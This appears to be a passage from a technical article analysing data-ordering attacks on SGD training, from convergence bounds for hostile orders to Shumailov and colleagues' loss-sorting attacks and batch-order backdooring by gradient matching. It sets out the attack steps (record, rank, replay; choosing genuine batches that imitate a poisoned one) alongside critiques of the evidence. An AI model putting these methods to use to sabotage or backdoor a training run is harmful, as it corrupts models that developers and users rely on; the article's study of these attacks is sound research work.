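At a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker who controls only the order of the data does as much damage as one who discards half of it. At 0.0001, the order-only attacker causes an error of just 0.025, which may be too small to matter. That error is still over a hundred times the ordinary variation between shuffles, because the variation shrinks even faster as the learning rate falls. The result for the attacker who discards half the data stays at 1 regardless of the learning rate. A milder selection attack, in which 60% of the points used are $+1$, would move the model to about 0.2 at low learning rates.

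Koloskova and colleagues prove a general form of the result in the last column. If training only ever uses one example, the squared gradient of the true loss is guaranteed to fall only to a level set by how far that example's gradient can differ from the full gradient. They also show that a better proof could not remove this limit.

Lowering the learning rate isn't free. Reducing the starting error a thousandfold takes about 7 epochs at 0.001 and about 70 at 0.0001.

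Lowering the learning rate also doesn't work when there is only one epoch. Suppose $x$ starts at 10 and the model makes one pass through the sorted data. A low learning rate leaves $x$ far from the data, and a high one leaves it near $+1$, because the last 500 points are all $+1$. With any constant learning rate, $x$ ends at least 0.91 from zero. A shuffled pass at a learning rate of 0.01 typically ends within about 0.06 of zero. Large language models train for only a few epochs, as Koloskova and colleagues note, so the argument that small steps help is much less reassuring for them.

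A falling learning rate can help. In this example, a rate of $1/t$ at step $t$ makes $x$ the plain average of the points seen so far, which is exactly zero at the end of the pass whatever the order. This result is exact only because every point has the same curvature.

Shumailov and colleagues found similar behaviour in a slightly less artificial case, fitting a straight line to noisy points. When they fed in the points one at a time, in order of error, the two parameters kept oscillating around the right answer without reaching it. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the swings in one parameter much larger, while larger batches damped them. The weakness is therefore in SGD itself and can occur without a neural network.

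### The worst, random and best orders

A running total of the gradient errors over an epoch helps explain why sorted data is so much worse than shuffled data. The error at each step is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient at fixed parameters. The total always returns to zero at the end of the epoch, but how far it gets from zero before then depends on the order. In the two-cluster example, it reaches 500 for the sorted data and only 1 for the alternating data. For a random shuffle, it is typically about 16 at the halfway point.

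The squares of these numbers are 250,000, 1 and about 250. In general, the squares grow like $N^2$ for the worst order, like $N$ for a random order, and hardly at all for the best orders. The known convergence rates differ by the same factors. The table gives these rates for $N$ examples and $K$ epochs, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Order | Error after $K$ epochs | $N=1{,}000$, $K=100$ |
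|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | $1/(NK)$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Worst fixed order | $1/K^2$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Random reshuffling | $1/(NK^2)$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Best chosen orders | $1/(N^2K^2)$ | $10^{-10}$ |

These rates hold for smooth losses whose average is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. They also assume a learning rate tuned to the length of the run. The rates for the shuffled and chosen orders also require the number of epochs to exceed roughly the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

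*Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2015) gave an early proof that reshuffling converges faster than sampling with replacement on strongly convex problems. Mishchenko and colleagues later proved the reshuffling rate in the table under weaker assumptions, and their result also covers shuffling once. *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (Cha, Lee and Yun, 2023) proved matching lower bounds that also account for the condition number. The only way to improve on the reshuffling rate for this whole class of problems is therefore to choose the orders.

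Mishchenko and colleagues also proved the rate for a fixed cyclic order, which repeats in every epoch, and they explicitly allow an adversary to pick the order. The rate matches an earlier lower bound by Safran and Shamir, so convergence really is this slow for some problems and orders. According to these rates, a worst-case order remains worse than sampling with replacement until there are more epochs than examples, which hardly ever happens with a large dataset.

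The proof treats each epoch separately and uses only the fact that each example appears once per epoch. So the same bound should apply to an attacker who picks a new order every epoch after seeing how training is going. Adapting the order may help the attacker in practice, but it can't push the error past this bound as long as every example still appears once per epoch.

If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the bounds of Mishchenko and colleagues have a noise term of $\eta^2SN\sigma^2/4$ for reshuffling and $\eta^2SN^2\sigma^2/2$ for a fixed order, where $\sigma^2$ again measures how much the gradients disagree at the best parameters. By these bounds, reaching high accuracy takes about $\sqrt{N}$ times as many steps with a fixed order as with reshuffling, or a thousand times as many for a million examples. Both bounds hold only for the very low learning rates mentioned earlier,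 below about $1/(NS)$.

Liu's guarantee that reshuffling is never worse than sampling with replacement doesn't need that restriction. With the best constant learning rate, the reshuffling bound becomes strictly better once the number of epochs exceeds $NS^2D^2/\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The single sorted pass shows that no such guarantee can hold for every order.

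Bad orders are rare, however. The chance that a random shuffle puts all 500 of the $-1$ points first is about one in $10^{299}$. Mishchenko and colleagues sampled 500,000 permutations of a real dataset of about 50,000 examples and estimated how much noise each would add. In their tests, training had converged much more slowly on unshuffled data than on shuffled data, but they judged the probability of drawing such a bad order by chance to be negligible. An attacker who can only choose the seed is therefore very unlikely to be able to stall training this way, though they may have other aims.

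### Orders that beat random ones

The last row of the table comes from *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022), which presents an algorithm that chooses the order to speed up training rather than disrupt it. The algorithm tries to keep the running total of gradient errors small, a task mathematicians call the herding problem.

An obvious way to choose a good order is to store every example's gradient from the previous epoch and greedily pick whichever example brings the running total closest to zero. This needs a great deal of memory and computation, and it can do worse than a random order. Lu and colleagues show that for some sets of gradients, the greedy order lets the total grow in proportion to $N$, which is about as bad as a hostile order, while a random order keeps it to about $\sqrt{N}$.

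GraB (short for "gradient balancing") avoids storing the gradients:

1. As each example's gradient comes in, the algorithm subtracts the average gradient of the previous epoch.
2. It either adds the result to a signed total or subtracts it, whichever keeps that total smaller.
3. Examples that it added go to the front of the next epoch's order, in sequence. Those that it subtracted go to the back, in reverse.

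Repeating this every epoch gradually improves the order. The extra memory needed is about the size of the model, regardless of the number of examples. For smooth losses, convex or not, Lu and colleagues prove a rate of $T^{-2/3}$ after $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $N^{1/3}T^{-2/3}$ for reshuffling $N$ examples. With 50,000 examples, the two rates differ by a factor of about 37. These are upper bounds, so the difference in real training may be smaller.

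In experiments, GraB generally converged faster than reshuffling on both training and held-out data. The experiments used a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits, a small image network on CIFAR-10, a recurrent language model and a small version of the language model BERT. GraB used the settings already chosen for reshuffling, so it had no advantage from extra tuning. Cha and colleagues proved that no method of choosing permutations can improve on GraB's dependence on $N$ and $K$ for strongly convex problems.

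These findings matter for attacks because they show that changing only the order has a measurable effect on real networks, even compared with a good shuffle. Lu and colleagues also took the final order from a completed GraB run and used it to train a new model from the start. This fixed order did about as well as the full algorithm for the linear classifier but not for the image network, probably because a good order depends on which solution the model is heading towards, and a convex problem like the linear classifier's has only one. If hostile orders behave the same way, an attacker who writes a single index file before training will do less well against a deep network than one who can keep adjusting the order.

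GraB also gives trainers one more legitimate reason to use a highly non-random order.

### Data stored by class

In practice, databases often store records by date or by label, and training systems sometimes read them in that order. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, measured how this order affects training. They made a shuffled copy and a label-sorted copy of each dataset, then trained linear models on Criteo, a large advertising dataset, and the image networks VGG and ResNet on CIFAR-10.

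Reading the data sequentially in every epoch worked about as well as reshuffling on the shuffled copy, but led to significantly lower accuracy on the sorted copy. A shuffle buffer holding 10% of the data recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A more elaborate scheme, which trains on one stream of data while looping over a random sample of it, did better than the buffer but fell short of a full shuffle.

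The buffer is inadequate because it shuffles only locally. When Xu and colleagues passed 500 negative examples followed by 500 positive ones through a buffer, almost all the negatives still came out first.

Their method, CorgiPile, applies the usual remedy of shuffling twice. It loads randomly chosen blocks of neighbouring examples into memory, then mixes all their examples together. If the dataset has 50 blocks of 20 examples and memory holds ten, the first 200 examples come from all over the dataset. The mix is still uneven, since ten random blocks will often include six or seven of one class, but it is far better than 200 negatives in a row. CorgiPile reached about the same accuracy as a full shuffle, and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures, it did so 1.5 times as fast as training that shuffled the data first.

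The theory behind CorgiPile also shows what someone who writes the files can still do. Xu and colleagues measure how clustered the blocks are by a factor $h$. It is 1 if each block is a random sample, and equals the number of examples per block if all the examples in a block are identical. For strongly convex losses the leading term of their error bound is

$$(1-\alpha)\,h\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

where $\alpha$ is roughly the share of blocks that fit in memory and $\sigma^2$ here limits the variance of the gradients. With a tenth of the blocks in memory and 20 identical examples in each, this term is 18 times as large as for sampling with replacement. So a supplier who groups similar examples together can slow training even when the program shuffles the blocks properly. The term still falls as training goes on, however, as one would expect of an attack that leaves every example in place. *Corgi^2*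 (2023) adds a partial shuffle before training, which mixes examples from several blocks and writes them out as new blocks. That should undo much of this kind of grouping.

### From smooth losses to deep networks

Part of the theory carries over without convexity. Koloskova and colleagues prove a bound for any smooth loss and any order at all, including orders with repeats and omissions. Up to a constant factor, the average squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most

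$$\frac{L(\theta_1)-L^*}{\eta T} + S^2\eta^2 V_\tau, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{1}{14\,S\eta}$$

Here $V_\tau$ is the largest squared running total of gradient errors within a stretch of $\tau$ steps. If an attacker always feeds the same example, the errors keep adding up and $V_\tau$ grows like $\tau^2$. Since $\tau$ is proportional to $1/(S\eta)$, the learning rate cancels and a fixed error remains. If every example appears once per epoch, the total returns to zero at the end of each epoch, so it can't keep growing. $V_\tau$ then stays below about $N^2$ times the gradient variance, and the second term vanishes as the learning rate falls. The difference between order-only and selection attackers therefore doesn't depend on convexity.

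The bound's guarantee is much weaker than in the convex case. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped changing the model, which may not be a good one. Koloskova and colleagues tested a small network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and both random shuffling schemes did better than sampling with replacement. Those experiments support the theory for random orders but don't test hostile ones.

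An order-only attack becomes harmless when $\eta S$ times the number of steps per epoch is well below 1, but practical learning rates are far too high to meet this condition. Even if $S$ is only 1, training with 391 steps per epoch would require a learning rate well under 0.0026. Shumailov and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 network at 0.1. Deep learning usually operates near the top of the two-cluster table, where sorted data does the most damage, and the accuracy that Xu and colleagues lost on sorted pictures fits this.

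These results do not cover batch normalisation or momentum, both common in deep learning. The theorems treat a batch gradient as the average of separate gradients, one for each example. Batch normalisation, used in many image networks including ResNet, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so the gradient of one picture depends on the others in its batch. Momentum averages recent gradients, which smooths out rapid alternation between classes but does little to offset a run of thousands of pictures of the same class.

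Large networks can often fit every training example at once, which should help the defender. At such a solution all the individual gradients are zero, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the noise terms in the convex bounds disappear for both random and worst-case orders. In a convex problem, an attacker who controls only the order could then delay training but not spoil the result.

A deep network has many solutions that fit the training data, some of which work better than others on new data, and the order of the data can influence which one training finds. The convergence bounds cover only the training loss, so they can't rule this out. In several of Shumailov and colleagues' attacks, the network fitted its training pictures perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

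## Attacks that sort clean training data by loss

To find the most harmful order for a neural network directly, an attacker would have to compute how the gradient of each batch interacts with the curvature of every other, which is slow. Shumailov and colleagues sort the data by loss instead. Loss is a quick proxy because examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients, and examples it gets right have gradients near zero. The attacker can even estimate the losses without access to the model. The attack leaves the examples and labels unchanged, which is unusual for a poisoning attack. Even clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct, generally alter the images. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) identifies reordering as the only attack it covers that leaves every sample unmodified.

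### Record, rank and replay

The attacker's code sits between the data loader and the model, and works in four steps:

1. **Record.** During the first epoch, the code passes every batch to the model unchanged and keeps a copy.
2. **Train a surrogate.** It trains a second model, the surrogate, on the same batches.
3. **Rank.** At the start of each later epoch, it runs the surrogate on everything it has recorded and sorts the data by loss.
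4. **Replay.** It feeds the recorded data to the model in the chosen order and keeps training the surrogate alongside. Each time the training program asks for a batch, the code fetches a real one, throws it away and supplies one of its own.

An attacker who uses a surrogate model needs no access to the target model and no prior knowledge of the data. An attacker with access to the target model can compute its losses directly.

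The surrogates in the experiments were much weaker than their targets. On CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18 and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. On CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, the target was ResNet-50 and the surrogate was MobileNet, a network designed for phones. On AGNews, a collection of news articles labelled by topic, both were simple text models. The target had three layers on top of the word embeddings, and the surrogate had one. Shumailov and colleagues report that sorting individual examples worked as well with a surrogate as with direct access to the target. The ranking probably only needs to roughly separate easy examples from hard ones.

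The attack uses four orders. Here they are for eight examples, numbered from the lowest loss (1) to the highest (8):

| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High to low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 8 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

The idea for these orders came partly from curriculum learning, in which researchers present examples in a deliberate order, often from easy to hard, to help a model learn. The low-to-high order has the same form as an ordinary curriculum.

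### Reordering batches and regrouping examples

The attacker can sort the recorded batches by average loss without changing their contents (reordering), or sort single examples by loss and cut the sorted list into new batches (regrouping). The paper calls regrouping "batch reshuffling", but it is unrelated to random reshuffling. In both versions, every example still appears once per epoch.

Suppose the eight examples have losses from 1 to 8 and arrived in the random batches {6, 2}, {8, 3}, {1, 4} and {7, 5}. Sorting these batches by average loss, from low to high, gives averages of 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 6. Regrouping the examples in order of loss gives {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, with averages of 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5.

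The contrast is much greater at realistic batch sizes. Averaging leaves random batches of 32 with only about 18% as much variation in loss as single examples, while regrouped batches keep almost all of it because their examples have nearly equal losses. Regrouping therefore gives the attacker nearly six times as much variation between batches, and about eleven times as much with batches of 128. Shumailov and colleagues give this as the reason regrouping does more harm. It implies that larger batches should protect only against reordering.

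Regrouping may also do harm in other ways. A half-trained surrogate is usually better at some classes than others, so sorting by loss tends to group pictures of the same class. Sorted batches also distort the statistics that batch normalisation uses. The experiments don't measure how much either effect contributes to the harm.

### Accuracy after a full attack

The table gives test accuracy in percent for attacks that start replaying recorded data in the second epoch. Shumailov and colleagues report the accuracy at the epoch with the best test loss in each run. The CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 32.

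| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordered, low to high | 79.1 | 54.0 | 90.4 |
| Reordered, high to low | 79.7 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Reordered, oscillating inward | 78.2 | 51.8 | 91.1 |
| Reordered, oscillating outward | 78.7 | 53.1 | 90.9 |
| Regrouped, low to high | 30.1 | 20.5 | 59.3 |
| Regrouped, high to low | 31.0 | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| Regrouped, oscillating inward | 28.9 | 31.4 | 89.2 |
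| Regrouped, oscillating outward | 26.1 | 18.0 | 65.9 |

The regrouping scores on CIFAR-10, which range from 26% to 31%, measure what ResNet-18 learns in one ordinary epoch. According to the paper, the best epoch in these runs was the first, when the attacker was still recording and had not yet changed anything. In almost all later epochs the network did no better than guessing, which gives 10%. The differences between the four orders are therefore just variation between runs. The best saved model would have had only one epoch of training, and the last would be useless.

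The paper makes the same remark about all the regrouping results, but this is hard to reconcile with the training accuracies listed beside the test scores for the other two datasets, which are 96% to 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 94% to 99% on AGNews. ResNet-50 can hardly fit 100 classes that well in a single pass. Either the training figures come from later epochs than the test figures, or the remark is true only of CIFAR-10.

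Which epoch the scores come from matters most for AGNews, where three of the orders lowered the score by 25 to 34 points and the inward oscillation lowered it by only 1.6. This gap gives no information about the orders if the scores come from the first epoch. If they come from later epochs, a likely reason for the gap is that only the inward oscillation ends each epoch on examples of middling loss, so the last updates before the test are fairly typical.

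A trainer would soon notice a network that did no better than guessing for 99 epochs, so regrouping for a whole run can sabotage a training job but hides only the cause of the failure. Even the cause would leave signs, because in the low-to-high order the training loss should climb through every epoch and drop back at the start of the next. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, and suggested checking whether the accuracy or the average pixel value varies strangely from batch to batch.

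The reordering results would be more worrying if the order of the batches really caused them. A classifier that scores 79% looks mediocre but functional, so a trainer with no baseline might accept it.

Shumailov and colleagues used high learning rates, which help the attacker. For CIFAR-10, they trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with Adam's usual default of 0.001. They used plain SGD at 0.1 for AGNews, and SGD with some momentum at 0.1 for CIFAR-100. They also tried other combinations of optimiser, momentum and batch size, and concluded that the attacks work well as long as the surrogate learns, doesn't converge straight away and has a high enough learning rate. Convergence theory also predicts that the effect of data order shrinks as the learning rate falls.

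### Fresh batches and frozen pictures

An attacker who replays recorded batches changes their order, but also keeps the same examples together in every epoch and freezes the data augmentation. Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of their pictures, with new alterations each time a picture is used. Here the alterations were random crops and rotations. The attacker's code records the pictures after this step, so the network trains on the same crop and rotation of each picture for the rest of the run.

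An extended version of the results includes attacks on fresh data, in which the attacker draws new batches every epoch before sorting them. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, reordering fresh batches lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 to 1.1 points, compared with 10.9 to 12.3 points for recorded batches, so about nine-tenths or more of the apparent effect of reordering disappears. Regrouping still did severe damage with fresh data, so reusing the same recorded images can't explain that damage.

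Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that resampling makes a large difference, and point out that it changes both the contents of the batches and the augmentation. They also note that some reordered models did better than normally trained ones. But they have no control that separates the effect of order from the effect of frozen augmentation. The obvious control would replay the recorded batches in a random order. If that run also scored about 79%, the sorting would have contributed nothing.

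Several pieces of evidence suggest that the frozen augmentation caused most of the damage. One is that training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher in the reordering attacks (99.4% to 99.6%) than in normal training (95.5%). We would expect this if the pictures stopped changing and the network could memorise them, but not if the attacker's ordering had obstructed training.

AGNews provides a rough check, because its text had no crops or rotations to freeze. Reordering recorded batches on AGNews had no clear effect, changing accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. This isn't a clean comparison, because the text model is also much simpler than the image networks.

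Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, compared frozen augmentation, applied once to the whole training set, with augmentation redrawn at every use. They found that augmentation improves accuracy only when it increases the number of distinct training examples. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, trained ResNet-18 on a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but larger. Replacing each picture with one fixed altered copy did not help on test pictures from the same source, and with strong alterations it made the model worse.

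If freezing augmentation is about as bad as using none, published comparisons of training with and without augmentation give an idea of the likely damage. The figures for a 1,001-layer ResNet come from a table in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017), and those for two small ResNets come from *Patch augmentation* (2019).

| Change | Points lost, CIFAR-10 | Points lost, CIFAR-100 |
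|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded batches in sorted order | 10.9–12.3 | 21.5–24.1 |
| Removing shifts and flips, 1,001-layer ResNet | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Removing patch augmentation, small ResNets | 8.0–8.5 | 15.9–17.3 |

All three losses roughly double from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The small ResNets scored 81% and 83% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and 44% and 52% on CIFAR-100, which is close to the scores of the attacked networks.

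The attack lowered accuracy more than removing augmentation did in either comparison. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so a well-tuned network need not fall to 79%. Part of the difference may arise because a frozen rotation is worse than none, since the network trains on tilted pictures and is then tested on upright ones. Sorting may also do more harm when the batches never change. Until someone runs the missing control, though, the drop of 11 to 12 points looks mainly like an effect of replaying old data.

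The replay also goes beyond what an order-only attacker can do, since that attacker may not repeat examples. The attacker supplied the old crop of each picture when the training program should have received a new one. Code that can do this could just as easily supply a different picture, so the objection that such an attacker might as well change the data fully applies.

The fair estimate of the damage from reordering whole batches on CIFAR-10 is therefore the 0.2 to 1.1 points of accuracy lost with fresh data. These figures come from individual runs. Jordan measured a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds on a different CIFAR-10 network, so a drop of 0.2 points could easily be chance. A drop of 1.1 points would be unusual for that network but may not be for one trained at such a high learning rate. There is therefore no good evidence that reordering whole batches can do more damage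 than an unlucky seed. Regrouping clearly can on image networks, because a fall from 90% accuracy to the level of guessing is far too large to be seed variation, even in a single run.

### One hostile epoch

Shumailov and colleagues also tested an attacker who interferes only briefly. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, shuffling the data randomly in every epoch except the tenth, when they used one of several attack orders. That one epoch undid much of the earlier training, and some of the damage lasted until the end of the run.

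The worst order filled each batch with pictures of a single class. An attacker needs only the labels to produce it, not a surrogate model or a ranking by loss. The same thing can happen by accident when a program batches class-sorted data before shuffling it. A trainer who noticed the sudden drop could return to the model saved after epoch nine.

Reordering whole batches from low to high loss only in epoch ten left the model about 3 points less accurate at epoch 100, a smaller effect that would be harder to notice. Frozen augmentation is unlikely to have caused this drop, since the other 99 epochs used ordinary data.

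But this result is hard to reconcile with the fresh-batch comparison, in which reordering for nearly the whole run lowered accuracy by at most about 1.1 points. One hostile epoch should not do more harm than 99. The fresh-batch results, however, use the best epoch of each run, while the one-epoch result uses the last. At a high learning rate, accuracy can vary widely from one epoch to the next, so some of the 3-point loss may be chance. The error bars in the published graph can't show whether it is, because they measure variation between batches within a run. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would settle the question.

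### A hundred digits at the front

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried a different way of choosing a hostile order in *Let the Neurons Die*. Their attack targets the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common component of neural networks that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output and the gradient that passes through it are always zero. The unit may then never recover, and engineers call it dead. To kill units, the attacker puts a few carefully chosen examples at the start of training.

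The attacker builds this opening one example at a time. For each candidate, the attacker starts from the model's initial weights, trains on the examples chosen so far plus the candidate, and adds up the weights in one layer. The attacker then adds the candidate with the lowest sum to the opening, because a low sum should make negative inputs more likely in the next layer. The rest of the training set follows, so the data still includes every example with its original label.

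Li and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They chose the opening from a pool of 5,000 digits. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Digits placed first | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 95.45 | 95.93 |
| 20 | 93.02 | 94.77 | 95.39 |
| 50 | 92.73 | 94.20 | 95.67 |
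| 75 | 91.95 | 93.77 | 95.27 |
| 100 | 92.06 | 93.82 | 95.04 |

With 100 chosen digits placed first, the network made 496 mistakes on the test set after five epochs instead of 407, so its accuracy was 0.9 points lower. That is a noticeable effect for one six-hundredth of the data, but the evidence is weak because each row is a single run with the same seed. Placing 20 digits first did twice as much harm in the end as placing 50, which suggests that chance accounts for at least a few tenths of a point. All four attacked runs finished below the normal one, but they are all compared with that single run, so an unusually good normal run would make all the attacks look more harmful than they are.

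Li and colleagues also did not run a control with 100 randomly chosen digits at the front. They measured accuracy but did not count dead units, so even if the drop in accuracy is real, it may have a cause other than dead units. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that they tested one network on one dataset for five epochs and that longer training might close the gap.

The attack requires a lot of access and computation for a small effect. The attacker needs the model, its initial weights and the training data. Choosing 100 digits from a pool of 5,000 takes nearly half a million trial updates, even if the attacker saves the model's state after each choice.

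In the same setting, changing the data worked much better than reordering it. Li and colleagues generated artificial digits designed to push the network towards a similarly damaged state, and added 200 of them, all with the same label, to the training set. In most cases accuracy after five epochs was about 86% to 88%, a drop roughly ten times as large as the one from reordering. The trainer shuffled the data normally, so the attacker needed no control over the order.

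### Replications and language models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 2021 results or a test of loss-sorting attacks on a large language model. The lack of a replication is a little surprising, since Shumailov and colleagues released their code and the CIFAR-10 experiments are small by current standards. Adding the missing control would take only a few more runs.

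*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses regrouping attacks on problems where one set of parameters is chosen to minimise a loss and another to maximise it. After enough epochs, the error bound under a hostile order falls like $1/K^2$ over $K$ epochs, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate that Mishchenko and colleagues proved for ordinary minimisation. The paper presents this as a justification of the attack's effectiveness. The theorem explains why a hostile order slows training, but not why ResNet-18 fell to the level of guessing and stayed there, because an error of $1/K^2$ still goes to zero.

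For language models, the closest evidence comes from curriculum learning. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three sorted training runs had used before their best results, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. The CIFAR-10 experiments lack this kind of control. The shuffled versions beat ordinary random training, so part of the benefit came from which texts the runs had used. The order also mattered, because the sorted versions did better than the shuffled ones.

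Data order can considerably affect small models. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted texts by estimates of how much each one influences training, and beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points with one type of model and 4.6 with another. The training loss spiked severely under these orders, but the spikes did not correlate significantly with benchmark results. An unusual loss curve is therefore a reason to check the data order, but it does not prove that the order harmed the model.

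Data order may matter less in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models from the Pythia family, a set of open language models built for research, on data in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The order affected training stability in the smaller models, and the differences narrowed in the larger ones. But the researchers hoped these orders would help training, so the results are weak evidence about the worst order an attacker could find.

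The recorded version of the attack is also poorly suited to language models. It must record a complete first epoch before it can start, so it has little to replay when a model trains on most of its text only once. An attacker would have to rank the text in advance with a surrogate model or sort the data already in memory. With 16 prefetched batches of 32 examples, for instance, the attacker could sort and regroup 512 examples at a time. Some batches would then be much harder than others, but there would never be a long run of hard ones. How much harm this would do is an open question.

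## Attacks that choose which clean examples share a batch

Sorting clean data by loss can slow or wreck training, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the model learns instead. To get that control, Shumailov and colleagues used the selection attacker, who can repeat some genuine examples and omit others. Their method, "batch-order backdooring", plants backdoors this way. They also tested a variant, "batch-order poisoning", that changes the model's answer for a single picture.

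### Imitating a poisoned batch

SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch, so two batches with the same average gradient have the same effect on the model. In the toy set of the numbers 1 to 6, an attacker might want the model to train on a 9. With a starting guess of zero, the poisoned batch {9, 1} and the genuine batch {4, 6} both have an average gradient of −5, so at a learning rate of 0.1 either batch moves the guess to 0.5.

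To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Add the trigger to some training pictures and label them all with the target class. This is the poisoned batch, and the model under attack never trains on it.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ that the poisoned batch would have at the current parameters.
3. Draw 300 random batches of unaltered, correctly labelled pictures and compute the gradient of each.
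4. Train the model on the genuine batch whose gradient is closest to $\hat g$.

Writing $g_B$ for the gradient of a genuine batch $B$, the attacker is looking for

$$\min_{B}\;\|\hat g - g_B\|^2$$

An attacker without access to the model computes the gradients on a surrogate model. Shumailov and colleagues also filled up to 30% of each batch with ordinary pictures, because choosing more of the batch improves the match but conflicts more with the gradients of normal training.

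CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, which make about $10^{115}$ different batches of 32, too many to search for the best one. Even the random search needs 24,000 gradient computations to choose 80 batches, about as many as 15 epochs of ordinary training use at that batch size. The attacker has to do this work during training, since the gradients depend on the current parameters. Unless the attacker has spare hardware, the delay would be easy to notice.

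### How many batches to try

Shumailov and colleagues support the method with an estimate of how many random batches the attacker needs. Let $q$ be the chance that one random batch has a gradient within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the target. The chance that $n$ batches all miss is $(1-q)^n$, so keeping the risk of failure down to $\delta$ takes

$$n = \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

batches. For a model with one parameter and fairly large batches, the batch gradients roughly follow a bell curve with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. For a small tolerance this gives

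$$q \approx \frac{2\epsilon}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\hat g-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Suppose the target is two standard deviations from the mean and the tolerance is a tenth of a standard deviation. About 1.1% of random batches are then close enough, so 275 tries give the attacker a 95% chance of success. If the trainer makes the batches four times as large, the standard deviation halves and the same target is four standard deviations away. With the same absolute tolerance, the attacker needs about 51,000 tries for a 95% chance.

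The bell curve overstates what the attacker can do, because an average can never lie outside the range of the values averaged. In the toy set, the poisoned batch {9, 9} has a gradient of −9 at a guess of zero, but no genuine number has a gradient below −6, so no batch of genuine numbers can match it. The attacker could train the model on {6, 6} repeatedly, but the guess would stop at 6.

With more than one parameter, the argument also requires the covariance matrix of the gradients to be non-singular, meaning that batch gradients vary at least a little in every direction. Shumailov and colleagues give an example where they don't. If every available gradient has the form $(x, 2x)$, the closest the attacker can get to $(1, 1)$ is $(0.6, 1.2)$, about 0.45 away.

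Large networks don't meet this condition. A batch gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so with $N$ training examples the batch gradients can vary in at most $N-1$ directions. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) trained a network with 5.75 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, its batch gradients have zero variance in more than 99% of directions.

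More data wouldn't fix this entirely, because the matrix is singular for any dataset. In an ordinary classifier, the predicted probabilities add up to one, and so do the entries of the correct label, so the gradients of the output layer's bias terms always add up to zero. This restriction doesn't hinder the attacker, because the poisoned batch's gradient satisfies it too. The shortage of examples is an obstacle, however, since a trigger that never occurs in the training data may have a gradient that no mixture of genuine pictures can reproduce.

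The published estimate for several parameters also seems to be wrong. It gives the number of tries after which each parameter has probably been matched by at least one batch, but the attacker needs a single batch that matches them all. With ten independent parameters and a 10% chance of matching each, the formula gives about 50 tries for 95% success, while the correct number is about 30 billion. A search over 300 batches therefore has no realistic chance of closely matching the gradient of a network with millions of parameters.

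### Why a poor match can be enough

The attack can still work, because the attacker doesn't need a close match. If the model takes a step on a genuine batch with gradient $g$, the loss $\hat L$ on the poisoned batch changes to roughly

$$\hat L(\theta-\eta g) \approx \hat L(\theta) - \eta\,\hat g\cdot g$$

Any genuine batch whose gradient $g$ points even slightly in the direction of $\hat g$ moves the model towards the backdoor. Expanding the attacker's objective gives $\|\hat g\|^2 - 2\,\hat g\cdot g + \|g\|^2$. The first term is fixed, so the search favours batches whose gradients are short and aligned with $\hat g$.

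To align a batch's gradient with a fixed direction, the attacker only needs to consider the gradient's component along that direction, however many parameters the network has. The best of 300 random batches typically has a component almost three standard deviations above the average. One such batch may do little, but the attacker can supply several in a row. Larger batches should weaken this attack too, because their gradients vary less, so even the best candidate gives a smaller push.

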